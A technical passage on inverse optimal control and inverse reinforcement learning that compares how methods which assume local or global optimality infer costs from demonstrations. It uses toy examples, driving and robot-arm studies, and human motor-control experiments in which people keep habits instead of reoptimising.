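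The full maximum entropy model must fit both the steering and the choice of road with the same two weights. If the driver steers the same way on both roads and takes B 90 percent of the time, the likelihood is highest at a length weight of about 0.15 and a risk weight of about 1.04. The ratio is 6.7, even further from the truth than before. These weights also fit the data badly, predicting an average swing of 1.74 instead of 1 and B on 60 percent of trips instead of 90. Comparing the predicted steering with recordings would reveal the problem. Checking only the routes in the earlier fit would miss it, because that fit matched the 90 percent exactly.

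The local weights have the opposite weakness, since they correctly describe what the driver cares about but mispredict where the driver will go. They are therefore suited to suggesting a better commute but not to forecasting traffic. Using them also requires assuming that the driver weighs risk the same way when choosing a road as when steering.

### Levine and Koltun's navigation test

In 2012, Levine and Koltun tested their method on a task with several basins and a known reward. A simulated demonstrator moves across a plane in continuous steps. The true reward has a Gaussian peak in the centre with four pits around it (in terms of cost, a valley surrounded by four hills), and each step adds a penalty equal to the squared size of the action. They fitted the reward with 25 Gaussian features on an even grid, plus the squared action.

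Levine and Koltun produced two kinds of demonstration from the same cost function. For the globally optimal ones, they solved a gridded version of the task and then refined the paths by continuous optimisation. For the locally optimal ones, they started from random actions and improved them, so a path could end up on the wrong side of a pit and stay there. Their plots cover 4 to 64 demonstrations, and they repeated each test eight times with new random starting positions.

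They scored a fitted cost by computing the globally optimal path under it from each of 32 new starting positions, then measuring how much worse those paths were, under the true cost, than the true best paths. This test is demanding for a local method because a cost that is accurate only near the demonstrations could easily make the planner go the wrong way around a pit.

Both versions of Levine and Koltun's method converged to the correct behaviour on both globally and locally optimal demonstrations. The version that fits a nonlinear function of the features needed more examples than the one that fits a weighted sum. The maximum entropy baseline, which assumes global optimality, did not converge to the correct behaviour when given locally optimal demonstrations, however many it received. A third method, which learns the long-run value of each state instead of its cost, also did badly, and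 Levine and Koltun attribute this to its features.

Local information was probably sufficient here because a Gaussian bump has a slope and a curvature some distance from its centre, so paths through different parts of the plane provide evidence about most of the 25 weights. The demonstrations also came straight from an optimiser, with no noise added, which suits a method that expands the cost around each demonstration.

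Levine and Koltun mention a confound in this comparison. Their maximum entropy baseline ran on a grid of states and actions, while their own method did not, so the baseline also suffered from discretisation error. Their robot-arm test suggests that this error matters, because the baseline had more of it there even though every demonstration was globally optimal. In the navigation test the baseline used a grid for both kinds of demonstration, so the grid alone can't easily explain why it failed to converge on one kind and not the other. But the globally optimal paths began as solutions on a grid, and may have suited a gridded method better. A cleaner test would compute the partition function accurately without a grid, which is feasible in one or two dimensions. The two-route calculation does this on paper and finds the same kind of error, so the conclusion is probably right, even if the size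 of the gap in 2012 is hard to interpret.

### Matching how people drive

Levine and Koltun also recorded people driving in a simulator with continuous control of the pedals and steering. They fitted the nonlinear version to sixteen 13-second demonstrations of aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles. The features were speed, distance from the lane centre, and Gaussians around the front, back and sides of other cars. The drivers' true cost is unknown, so they compared paths planned under the fitted cost with held-out human drives from the same starting states. The table lists the time spent within two car lengths of another car.

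| Style | Path | Average speed | Time close behind | Time close in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Fitted | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Fitted | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Fitted | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

The three styles are easy to tell apart in the fitted paths, even with so little data. The match is looser for the tailgater, whose fitted paths are 15 percent slower than the human ones.

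Even a close match would not show that the cost is right. A driver who likes to sit behind other cars and a driver who is in a hurry but stuck in traffic both follow closely at the speed of the car in front, so their average speed and following time are the same. If the next lane clears, the first driver stays behind and the second overtakes. A cost fitted to either driver could match every number in the table and still predict the wrong manoeuvre when the traffic changes.

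*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) makes this point formally for controllers that replan at every step and carry out only the first action of each plan. Parameters can reproduce every observed action without being the true ones, and without further conditions they may predict the wrong actions in new states. Parameters that are not unique may still predict well, so the paper treats recovering the objective and predicting new actions as separate questions.

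### Later comparisons on recorded driving

Later studies tested the local method on data from real traffic, where it mostly did worse than the alternatives. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that even local optimality may not hold on real roads. Wu, Sun and colleagues agree in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020). They compared Levine and Koltun's method with one that estimates the partition function from sampled trajectories. When two cars approach the same point, their sampler generates trajectories for both yielding and going first, so it covers more than one basin.

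For cars crossing a roundabout without interacting, the two methods performed about equally well. Wu and colleagues trained on 80 trajectories and tested on 33, and the average distance between predicted and actual positions was 0.21 metres with sampling and 0.23 metres with the local method. For cars merging in front of or behind another car, the error was 0.066 metres with sampling and 0.14 metres with the local method. This is roughly what one would expect if the local method did worse mainly because it ignores the choice between basins. But a third method, which represents all the alternatives by one optimal trajectory, also had an error of 0.14 metres when merging, and the errors varied widely between test cases.

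Wu and colleagues also report much higher likelihoods for their own method. They computed these likelihoods from their own samples, as they did in training, so the distances are fairer evidence. They also found that the local method took 60 to 90 minutes to train, compared with about 5 for theirs, was sensitive to noise and to the choice of features, and had numerical problems with the Hessian.

The highway experiments in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* showed a larger gap. The table gives the prediction error in metres at each dataset's longest horizon.

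| Method | Massachusetts highway, 3 s ahead | US-101 in California, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.023 | 4.919 |
| Levine and Koltun's local likelihood | 0.987 | 4.530 |
| One trajectory, optimised by gradient descent | 0.660 | 2.138 |
| One trajectory, optimised by a standard local planner | 0.786 | 1.874 |
| Many trajectories, sampled with noise | 0.637 | 1.860 |

The local method did hardly better than assuming that every car keeps its current speed and direction. The paper attributes this to the inaccuracy of the Laplace approximation. Ignoring other basins seems a less likely cause, because the methods that compare each demonstration with a single locally optimised trajectory performed nearly as well as the sampling method. Those methods also train on what a planner does under the current weights, which is close to what the test measures, while the local method never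 runs a planner during fitting.

Mehrdad and colleagues generated their demonstrations from known weights, so their experiments come closer to testing whether the cost is right. They argue that trajectories sampled around a demonstration may miss informative alternatives elsewhere, so their method instead adds the trajectory that a planner produces under each new set of weights. On point-mass courses with one, four and five obstacles, it converged in six, two and two iterations, respectively. One of the two methods that sample locally never learned to avoid the obstacles. However, they attribute this failure to two conflicting features, and their own method also failed on the four-obstacle course when they removed its step checks, regularisation and shortened trajectories. Neither of the locally sampling methods used Levine and Koltun's likelihood, so the comparison provides little evidence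 about that method in particular.

The driving studies measure prediction, so a method can score well by learning people's habits. A risk weight of 6.2 predicts the habitual commuter's route better than the true weight of 1. A global method could therefore score higher in every one of these comparisons and still be wrong about what drivers want.

### What only the choice of route can reveal

How much Levine and Koltun's method loses by making no use of global optimality depends on the features.

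Suppose route A has a toll of 1 and a second driver has weights of 1 on length, 1 on risk and 4 on tolls. Route A now costs 16, so B is the global optimum at 15. Steering doesn't change the toll, so the local likelihood doesn't depend on the toll's weight, just as it didn't depend on the cup penalty outside its margin. A gradient-based fit leaves the weight at its starting value, and any penalty on large weights pushes it to zero. With a toll weight of zero, a planner would send this driver down A.

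If the other two weights are known, a global method that assumes exact optimality can infer that the toll weight is at least 3. A global method that uses the maximum entropy model can estimate the weight itself from the percentage of trips on which the driver takes B, which the model predicts to be 73 percent for this driver. After 100 trips, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.23.

More generally, the local likelihood is the same for any two sets of weights that give the same total gradient and Hessian at every demonstration. The simplest case is a feature that is constant within each basin, whose weight has no effect, but two features can also be impossible to separate. Suppose fuel use is a tenth of the length plus a fixed amount for the hills on each road. Within a road, a weight of 1 on length and 0 on fuel gives the same slopes and curvatures as 0.5 on length and 5 on fuel.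 Only a comparison between roads with different hills can distinguish the two sets of weights.

Two recent papers give conditions for recovering the unknown parameters. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) shows that when the first-order conditions are linear in these parameters, they determine them uniquely if the coefficient matrix has full column rank. The toll contributes a column of zeros, so the condition fails. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* proves that the weights are identifiable, at least among nearby values, if every small change in them would alter the observed trajectory. A slightly higher toll weight doesn't alter the best path along B, so this condition fails too. For a driver who always takes the best road, even a global method therefore gives only a lower bound on the toll weight.

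For the maximum entropy model, the size of the loss can be calculated. The information that each trip carries about the weights equals the covariance of the features under the model, and this splits by basin:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\Phi \mid \text{basin})\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid \text{basin}]\big)$$

A local method uses only the first term. Suppose a driver has weights of 1 and 1, pays no toll, and follows the model, and so has no habit. If we know the length weight, steering contributes 0.625 to the information about the risk weight and the choice of road contributes 0.045. A method that ignores the choice therefore loses about 7 percent of the information about risk and all of the information about the toll.

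The second term is largest when the two roads have about the same cost and the driver's choice varies from day to day. If the toll weight were 10, the model would predict B on 99.9 percent of trips, so 100 recordings would probably all show B and give only a lower bound on the weight. An experimenter who wants to measure such a weight should offer alternatives with nearly equal costs.

Even then, the experimenter has to rule out habit. On this commute, the habitual driver and the driver who minds the toll steer identically and both mostly take B, so no method can tell them apart using these recordings alone. Removing the toll would distinguish them, because the driver who minds it should then mostly take A, whose cost is now 12, while the habitual driver will probably keep taking B.

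## How other inverse methods treat local and global optima

The methods described so far score a demonstration by its probability. Many researchers in robotics and biomechanics skip the probability model and look for weights that make the demonstration optimal, or as close to optimal as the features allow. They may check that the slope of the cost is zero at the demonstration, compute an optimal movement and compare it with the recording, or try to prove that no other movement has a lower cost. If the demonstration is only locally optimal, these approaches can give different weights even when the recording is perfect and only one weight is unknown.

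### A double well with a tilt

Let a movement be a single number $u$, with cost

$$C(u) = (u^2 - 1)^2 + \theta u$$

The first term has two equally deep minima, at $-1$ and $1$, with a local maximum between them. The weight $\theta$ tilts the curve, so a positive $\theta$ makes the right-hand minimum shallower. If the true $\theta$ is 0.2, the slope $4u^3 - 4u + \theta$ is zero at three points.

| $u$ | Type of point | Cost | Curvature |
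|---|---|---|---|
| −1.024 | Global minimum | −0.202 | 8.59 |
| 0.050 | Top of the ridge | 1.005 | −3.97 |
| 0.974 | Local minimum | 0.197 | 7.38 |

The demonstrator is at 0.974, the bottom of the shallower well, and could lower its cost by 0.40 by moving to the deeper one. We know everything about the cost function except $\theta$.

### Methods that test the optimality conditions

An optimality-condition method picks the weights that bring the demonstration closest to satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum. Here the only condition is that the slope is zero, so the method minimises $(4u^3 - 4u + \theta)^2$ at $u = 0.974$. This gives the correct answer, $\theta = 4u - 4u^3 = 0.2$, and the left-hand well doesn't affect the calculation.

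When there are constraints, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace the zero-slope condition. They allow a nonzero slope if the constraints balance it, and a multiplier for each constraint measures how much it contributes. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, introduced a method that uses these conditions for problems such as estimating what consumers value from what they buy. They assumed a convex cost, so every point that satisfies the conditions is a global minimum, and their method didn't have to distinguish local from global optima.

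Researchers have since applied the idea to movements whose costs are not convex. Englert, Vien and Toussaint (2017) used the name "inverse KKT" for their work on robot manipulation. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, worked in continuous time, where $f(x,u)$ gives the rate of change of the state and $\ell(x,u)$, a weighted sum of features, is the cost per unit of time. Their conditions are

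$$\dot p + \nabla_x \ell + (\nabla_x f)^\top p = 0, \qquad \nabla_u \ell + (\nabla_u f)^\top p = 0$$

The costate $p(t)$ measures how much the remaining cost would change if the state at time $t$ were slightly different. Johnson and colleagues evaluate the derivatives along the recorded trajectory, which leaves only the weights and the costate unknown. Both appear linearly, so the method can minimise the total squared violation without planning any movements, by solving one matrix differential equation and one least-squares problem.

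In simulations of a linear system, a unicycle and an elastic rod, Johnson and colleagues found this method faster than three methods that plan repeatedly. It recovered the true cost better than those methods when perturbations to the system were small, and about as well when they were large.

Johnson and colleagues look for weights that make the observation "a local extremal solution", and an extremal need not be a minimum. If the demonstrator in the double well had been at 0.050, on top of the ridge, the method would still have returned $\theta = 0.2$ with no violation. For a demonstration at $u = 0.5$, it returns $\theta = 1.5$, again with no violation, but the curvature there is $-1$. Under that weight, a planner starting just to the right of 0.5 would settle at 0.65, and one starting just to the left would settle at $-1.15$.

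The same thing can happen with the cup if the reach is described only by the sideways distance $a$ between the hand and the middle of the cup, and the straight path, which takes the least effort, goes right over the middle. At $a = 0$, the effort is then at its minimum and the penalty for hitting the cup is at its maximum. If both are smooth, both have zero slope there, so the method accepts any weight on the penalty. A recording of someone knocking the cup over is therefore compatible with that person caring a great deal about not hitting it. In the full space of torques, points like this are usually saddles, where some changes raise the cost and others lower it.

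One can catch these cases by checking the sign of the curvature under the fitted weights, which Levine and Koltun's likelihood requires anyway. Planning a movement with the fitted weights also helps. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) points out that researchers who use inverse KKT rarely do this. The paper also criticises the approach for its sensitivity to noise, but inverse KKT can mistake a ridge for an optimum even without noise.

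### Bilevel methods and the inner solver's basin

A bilevel method has an inner loop that computes the optimal movement for trial weights and an outer loop that adjusts the weights until this movement matches the data. Mombaur, Truong and Laumond (2010) used one to model the paths people take when walking to a goal, and then put the model on a humanoid robot. Johnson and colleagues describe the outer loop as minimising the squared distance between the predicted and recorded trajectories with a derivative-free search.

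The inner solver determines what such a method assumes about the demonstrator. The table compares a solver that always finds the global minimum of the double well with one that starts at the demonstration and moves downhill.

| Trial $\theta$ | Global solver finds | Squared error | Local solver finds | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 1.047 | 0.0053 | 1.047 | 0.0053 |
| −0.20 | 1.024 | 0.0025 | 1.024 | 0.0025 |
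| −0.01 | 1.001 | 0.0007 | 1.001 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | −1.001 | 3.90 | 0.999 | 0.0006 |
| 0.20 | −1.024 | 3.99 | 0.974 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −1.047 | 4.08 | 0.946 | 0.0008 |

The local solver gives zero error at the true value, $\theta = 0.2$, while the global solver gives the best fit at $\theta = 0$, approached from below. The predicted movement is then 1.000 instead of 0.974, which looks like a good fit, but the inferred cost has no tilt.

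The global solver's error jumps from 0.0007 to 3.90 because the global minimum switches from one well to the other. For small $\theta$, the cost is about $\theta$ at the bottom of the right-hand well and about $-\theta$ at the bottom of the left-hand well. As $\theta$ increases through zero, the minimum cost changes continuously, but its location jumps from 1 to $-1$. An outer loop that follows the slope of the error doesn't help either. At the true weight, $\theta = 0.2$, the error falls as $\theta$ falls, so a search that starts there moves away.

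*Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (Byravan, Monfort and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar difficulty with planners for robot arms. The cost of the planner's solution is a discontinuous function of the weights, and the resulting local optima can trap a gradient-based fit at the wrong weights.

In practice the inner solver is usually local, so its starting point matters. A solver that always starts at $u = -1$ stays in the left-hand well until $\theta$ falls below about $-1.54$, when that well disappears and the solver moves to 1.155. This is the closest it gets to the demonstration, so the fit returns $\theta \approx -1.54$, which has the wrong sign. If the solver starts at the demonstration instead, its solution also jumps, at $\theta \approx +1.54$, but this is far enough from the true weight not to affect the fit.

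Improving the planner in a bilevel method can make the inferred weights worse. The method assumes only local optimality if its inner solver starts at the recorded movement. Replacing that solver with a planner that searches many routes makes the method assume global optimality, so a demonstrator who takes a worse route out of habit will appear to dislike the better one.

Methods that compare costs instead of positions have the same problem. The approach of Abbeel and Ng, which Johnson and colleagues included in their comparison, requires the demonstration to cost less, by some margin, than every movement the planner has found so far. Once the planner has found $u = -1$, where the cost is $-\theta$, this requires $0.0026 + 0.974\,\theta < -\theta$. Only negative values of $\theta$ satisfy the inequality, so the method rules out the true weight.

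Bečanović and colleagues speed up the bilevel method by removing the inner loop. They search for the weights, the predicted movement and the multipliers together, and require the predicted movement to satisfy the KKT conditions. They still minimise the distance from the predicted movement to the recording. For the double well, this gives a prediction of 0.974 and $\theta = 0.2$.

They acknowledge that their version is not strictly equivalent to the bilevel one, because the KKT conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. The search could stop at a ridge. They start the search from a movement that an inner solver has already optimised, which probably keeps it in that movement's basin. On a simulated two-joint reach with five features, their version gave the same results as the bilevel method in a fifteenth of the time. However, they excluded torque limits and path constraints,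 so this reach may have had only one basin.

### Proving that a demonstration is globally optimal

Neither a zero slope nor a local solver can show that a movement is globally optimal. A certificate can. For the double well with $\theta = 0.2$, it is enough to rewrite the cost (up to rounding) as

$$C(u) = -0.2024 + (u^2 - 1.0488)^2 + 0.0976\,(u + 1.0241)^2$$

Squares are never negative, so no movement has a cost below $-0.2024$. Both squares are zero at $u = -1.024$, which proves without a search that this is the global minimum. At the demonstration the squares add up to 0.40, which is how much the demonstrator could have lowered the cost.

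For movements that unfold over time, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman conditions play this role. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, built an inverse method on them, and Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, give a shorter version. It uses a function $V(t, x)$, which is meant to be a lower bound on the cost still to come from state $x$ at time $t$. For every time, state and action, it has to satisfy

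$$\ell(x,u) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla_x V^\top f(x,u) \ge 0$$

and it has to be zero at every permitted final state.

The left-hand side is the cost at a given moment minus the amount by which $V$ falls at that moment, so we can think of it as waste. The total waste over a movement is the movement's total cost minus $V$ at the start. Since waste is never negative, no movement from that start can cost less than $V$ there. If the waste is zero throughout the demonstration, its cost equals this minimum, so it is globally optimal.

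The first-order conditions can also be derived from a certificate. If waste is never negative and is zero along the demonstration, it is at a minimum there, so its slopes with respect to the state and action must be zero (as long as neither is at a limit and $V$ is smooth enough). Writing out those slopes gives Johnson and colleagues' two equations, with $\nabla_x V$ as the costate. Their method checks the slopes along the recorded path, while a certificate also requires waste to be nonnegative everywhere else.

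Real demonstrations involve some waste, so Rouot and Lasserre allow a total of up to $\varepsilon$ and let $V$ at the final state lie between $-\varepsilon$ and zero. The demonstration is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the global optimum. They look for the cost $\ell$ and the function $V$ that minimize $\varepsilon$. Both enter the conditions linearly, so the fitting problem is convex, and the result doesn't depend on a starting guess.

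A certificate still can't recover the tilt from a demonstrator in the wrong well. For each $\theta$, the smallest possible slack in the double well is the demonstration's excess cost over the global minimum. This is 0.40 at the true weight and 0.0026 at $\theta = 0$, so the method returns $\theta = 0$. Slack this small is little indication that the estimate is wrong.

### What limits the size of a certificate

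The inequality has to hold at infinitely many points, so it can't be checked point by point. Pauwels and colleagues therefore restrict $\ell$, $V$ and the dynamics to polynomials, and try to write the waste as a combination of squares, as in the double-well example. Semidefinite programming, a standard type of convex optimisation, can find such a combination. But the matrix it uses grows quickly with the size of the problem, since it has $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows for $n$ variables and polynomials of degree $2k$.

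Pauwels and colleagues handled problems with five variables at degree 10. Rouot and Lasserre handled six or seven, counting time, states and actions, with a $V$ of degree 12. A two-joint arm already has seven variables, and at degree 12 the matrix has 1,716 rows. A four-joint arm has 13 variables and needs 27,132 rows at the same degree. The equations of an arm also contain sines and cosines, and replacing them with polynomials requires more variables.

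Polynomials also fit poorly where two routes are equally good. In one example from Pauwels and colleagues, a point on a line between $-1$ and $1$ has to leave the interval as fast as possible, with a maximum speed of 1. The best exit time from position $x$ is $1 - |x|$. No polynomial matches this function exactly, because it has a sharp peak at zero, where leaving to the left and leaving to the right take equally long. For the two-dimensional version, both papers report a smaller $\varepsilon$ when data from around the centre are left out. An obstacle in the middle of a workspace creates the same kind of crease, so certificates are hardest to compute in the problems where knowing the best basin matters most.

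The method can work very well when the polynomials are flexible enough. Rouot and Lasserre tested it on a linear system with a true cost of $2x_1^2 + 0.5x_1x_2 + x_2^2 + u^2$, using 500 data points. With a $V$ of degree 4, the fitted weight on $x_1^2$ was 0.78 instead of 2, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.07. At degree 10 they recovered every weight, and $\varepsilon$ fell to 0.0000045. When they removed the control term from the candidate features, $\varepsilon$ rose to 0.31. They suggest using $\varepsilon$ to test whether the candidate features are rich enough.

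However, a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't show that the cost is right. In another test, the demonstrations steered a system equivalent to a unicycle to a target in the shortest possible time, which always requires full speed. Allowing fourth powers of the controls produced the cost $(1 - u_1^2 - u_2^2)^2$, with $\varepsilon = 0$. This cost is zero for any full-speed trajectory, whatever its direction. The minimum-time cost had $\varepsilon = 0.08$ at the same degree of $V$, so choosing the smallest $\varepsilon$ would have selected the meaningless cost.

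Pauwels and colleagues found many such solutions when they searched over general polynomials. Any cost that is the rate of change of a function of the state is another, because it has the same total for every movement with the same start and end. Pauwels and colleagues recovered the true costs only after adding a penalty that favours polynomials with few terms. The right strength for this penalty is hard to choose when the true cost is unknown. Rouot and Lasserre avoid the penalty by restricting the search to a short list of low-degree terms, which brings back the question of whether the list is right.

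Both papers use small simulated problems with noise-free demonstrations. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025), which cites Pauwels and colleagues, addresses systems with random dynamics.

### How far a demonstration is from anything the features can explain

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions for Inverse Optimal Control*, test the features before trying to interpret the weights. They consider the set $\mathcal{G}$ of all movements that are globally optimal for some choice of weights. If $y$ is the recorded movement, their measure is the squared distance from $y$ to the nearest member of that set:

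$$p^* = \min_{x \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert y - x \rVert^2$$

If this distance is large, no weighting of the features can reproduce the recording, and the researcher needs different features. The distance is in the units of the movement, such as degrees or centimetres. The violation computed by an optimality-condition method is harder to judge, because a good value varies a lot from problem to problem.

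Bečanović and colleagues assume that every feature is convex and that the permitted movements form a convex set. The first-order conditions then describe $\mathcal{G}$ exactly, and a linear program can test whether the recording belongs to it. Finding the member nearest the recording is harder, because the conditions multiply the unknown weights by the unknown movement. For quadratic features, they therefore bound the distance, using a local bilevel search for the upper bound and a semidefinite program for the lower bound. If even the lower bound exceeds the error the researcher can tolerate, the features are inadequate.

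In a test on 100 noisy points in two dimensions with five quadratic features, the true average distance to $\mathcal{G}$ was 4.09. The bilevel search also found 4.09, and the lower bound was 3.78. Keshavarz and colleagues' method chose weights whose optimum was 6.98 away on average, because it minimises violation of the optimality conditions rather than distance.

For strictly convex quadratic features without constraints, Bečanović and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{G}$ is connected and that the best movement changes continuously with the weights, so the jump in the double well can't occur there. With the double well's nonconvex cost, $\mathcal{G}$ has a gap. If $\theta$ can have either sign, the global minimum never lies strictly between $-1$ and 1. The demonstration at 0.974 is just inside this gap, 0.026 from the nearest global optimum. This distance is the error that remained in the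 bilevel fit with a global solver.

Bečanović and colleagues suggest extending the test to nonconvex features by measuring the distance to the nearest local minimum instead. Without constraints, this adds the requirement that the Hessian is positive definite. In the double well, the local minima for all values of $\theta$ cover all points above 0.577 and all points below $-0.577$, so the demonstration at 0.974 now has a distance of zero.

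The two versions can lead to different conclusions about whether the features are adequate. Suppose the true $\theta$ is 1.428 and the demonstrator is at the local minimum at 0.7. The distance to the global optima $\mathcal{G}$ is 0.3, which might lead a researcher to discard the features. The distance to the local optima is zero, because the features are right and the demonstrator chose the worse minimum. A large distance to $\mathcal{G}$ with a small distance to the local optima therefore suggests a locally optimal demonstrator, although wrong features could produce the same pattern.

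### Comparing routes on a coarse graph

A robot that has learned a cost from local information must still choose which basin to search in a new arrangement of obstacles. *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control*, a forerunner of Byravan and colleagues' paper, points out that the correct starting route is then unknown, and that a local planner may refine a route no person would accept. Byravan and colleagues argue that people object mostly to coarse properties of a robot's path, such as the side from which it approaches an object, rather than to fine detail. They therefore learn the cost on a graph of arm postures and leave the detail to a local optimiser.

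The arms have seven joints, far too many for a regular grid, so the method builds its graph from random postures. It draws a straight line between the starting and final postures and samples around points along it, taking more samples and spreading them more widely near the middle. Each posture connects to its nearest neighbours. A two-dimensional illustration uses 1,000 postures with five neighbours each.

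For each demonstration, Byravan and colleagues find the path through the graph that stays closest to it. They then fit the weights with the maximum entropy model, as Ziebart and colleagues did on a road network. To plan a new movement, they build a new graph, take the lowest-cost path or draw several at random, and smooth each one with a local optimiser. The robot carries out the path with the lowest final cost.

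The graph-based method was designed for tasks such as carrying a cup of water upright without passing it over a laptop, with about 50 demonstrations per task from four people. Its roughly 100 features are binary, so their slope and curvature are zero almost everywhere, and a method that relies on derivatives at the demonstration would get no information from them. The graph-based method needs only each feature's value at each posture.

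The fit can account only for routes in the graph. Byravan and colleagues assume that demonstrations stay fairly close to the straight line between the two postures, so the graph might not include a long detour around a shelf. If the graph is sparse near an obstacle, its closest path to a demonstration could pass on the other side of the obstacle, which would put the demonstration in the wrong basin before the fit begins. Wu and colleagues' traffic sampler has the same limitation.

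Even if the graph contains the right routes, the fitted cost can represent a habit as a preference, as it did with the commuter. For example, a graph for the double well might have only two nodes, at $-1$ and $1$. If the demonstrator always stays on the right, the estimate of $\theta$ goes to minus infinity. The right-hand well is then the deeper one under the fitted cost, although it is actually the shallower one.

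## Whether people move in globally optimal ways

Treating habits as preferences would do little harm if people rarely kept high-cost habits. Researchers can't tell from recordings of everyday movement how often people do, because nobody knows the true cost of a reach or a step. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (2012), add that researchers who infer a cost function from a set of recordings can't use the same recordings to test whether the movement was optimal. Researchers can therefore learn more by changing the task so that the old movement becomes a poor one under almost any plausible cost function, and then observing whether people move differently.

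### Evidence that people reoptimise

The best-known case for optimality is Todorov and Jordan's *Optimal Feedback Control as a Theory of Motor Coordination* (2002). In their theory, people correct a movement as they make it, following the rule that minimises task error and effort together. They leave deviations that don't affect the task uncorrected, because a correction takes effort and adds noise. Suppose two fingers have to push with a total force of 10 newtons. If they push with 6 and 4, neither adjusts. If they push with 6 and 5, both ease off by about half a newton. Over many repetitions, the split between the fingers should vary much more than the total. The local likelihood likewise assigns a large variance to directions in which the cost curves gently.

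People also seem to reoptimise when their surroundings change. Suppose a robot pushes someone's hand sideways during a reach. A person who only learned to cancel the push would return to their old path, while a person who reoptimised would take whatever path is now best, which may differ from the old one. Izawa and colleagues (2008), in *Motor Adaptation as a Process of Reoptimization*, report that adaptation looks more like reoptimising. They propose that people learn to predict what their motor commands will do in the new environment and use these predictions to search for a better plan.

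Success on the usual laboratory tasks is good evidence that people respond to costs, but it doesn't show that they find the best of several basins. Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010), in *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization*, point out that these tasks, including reaching and adapting to force fields, have a single optimum of error and effort. On such tasks a locally optimal movement is also globally optimal, so success supports the assumptions of local and global optimality equally.

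### Two ways to steady a wrist

Ganesh and colleagues therefore built a task with two separate solutions. A machine shook the participant's wrist, and the participant had to keep the swing within 3 degrees. Participants could do this by tensing the opposing wrist muscles hard or by relaxing them, but not by tensing them moderately, because the machine measured the muscles' electrical activity and adjusted the size of the shaking accordingly. The two solutions allowed about the same error, but the tense one took far more effort. For any cost that increases with error and effort, the relaxed solution was the global optimum and the tense one was only a local optimum.

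Five people alternated between sets of three free trials and sets of three forced trials, each lasting 110 seconds. In the forced trials, they had to start at 30 or 70 percent of their maximum tension, guided by a display that switched off after five seconds. The first forced set put them in the solution they had not chosen, and the second returned them to the one they had. In the free trials after each forced set, all five stayed with the solution they had just practised, even when it was the tense one and they had already used the relaxed one for several trials.

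Within each solution, however, participants did reduce their effort. Ganesh and colleagues ran a second version with ten other people, in which the gap between the solutions narrowed during the trial. The shaking gradually slowed, so participants could lower their tension by 0.118 percentage points per second without changing the swing. They lowered it by 0.252 on average, accepting a slightly larger swing in return for less effort.

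In the narrowing version, people also crossed the gap during forced trials, passing through levels of tension at which they failed the task. They were returning to the solution from their previous free trials, and seven of the ten jumped towards the tense solution to do so. They then repeated the jump at about the same point in later free trials. Eight of the ten said that their only strategy was to keep the wrist inside the target.

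Five more people did only free trials, so they could not have been remembering an instruction from forced trials. The shaking frequency sometimes changed abruptly, and they then went back to the tension they had used earlier at the new frequency, even when their current tension would have worked. They had apparently learned a link between frequency and tension.

An inverse method would have trouble with these data. Each person in the first version practised both solutions, so about half of the free trials after forcing used the tense one. If the two basins are equally wide, a maximum entropy model can fit an even split only if effort has zero weight. But tension fell steadily within each solution, which shows that the weight is positive. The commuter example has the same problem, except that here the experimenters know which solution takes less effort.

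The experiment lasted only about an hour, and the participants held a posture instead of making a movement. Ganesh and colleagues say it isn't clear how the effect carries over to movement, where the body's dynamics provide extra feedback.

### Muscles that keep working for no benefit

De Rugy and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile even with local optimality. Fifteen volunteers, including two of the researchers, moved a cursor to 16 targets by pushing with the wrist. In most of the experiments, a computer calculated the cursor's position from the activity of five wrist muscles, so the researchers could change how each muscle affected the cursor.

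For six people, the experimenters stopped one muscle from having any effect on the cursor. Anyone minimising effort should gradually stop using that muscle. Instead, its activity rose to 2.87 times the earlier level and stayed there for 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. The participants had kept their old pattern of muscle activity and scaled it up until the remaining muscles could move the cursor far enough. For six people, the computer instead added noise to one muscle's output. This made their aim worse, but they used the noisy muscle as much as before.

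A mismatch between what people saw and what they felt might explain these results, so de Rugy and colleagues also weakened a real muscle by stretching it while stimulating it electrically. A model that minimises effort predicted that the muscle's activity would rise by 17 percent, because stronger neighbouring muscles could take over some of the work, but it rose by 80 percent. Scaling up the original pattern of muscle activity accounted for 87 percent of the variation in activity after the damage, while the effort-minimising model accounted for 6 percent.

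The people with the useless muscle were not stuck in a local optimum. Using that muscle slightly less would have saved effort without moving the cursor, so the slope of the cost was not zero. The usual effort cost, the sum of squared muscle activities, also has only one local minimum in a task like this. A method that assumes local optimality would therefore be wrong too, and would probably infer that these people hardly mind effort in that muscle.

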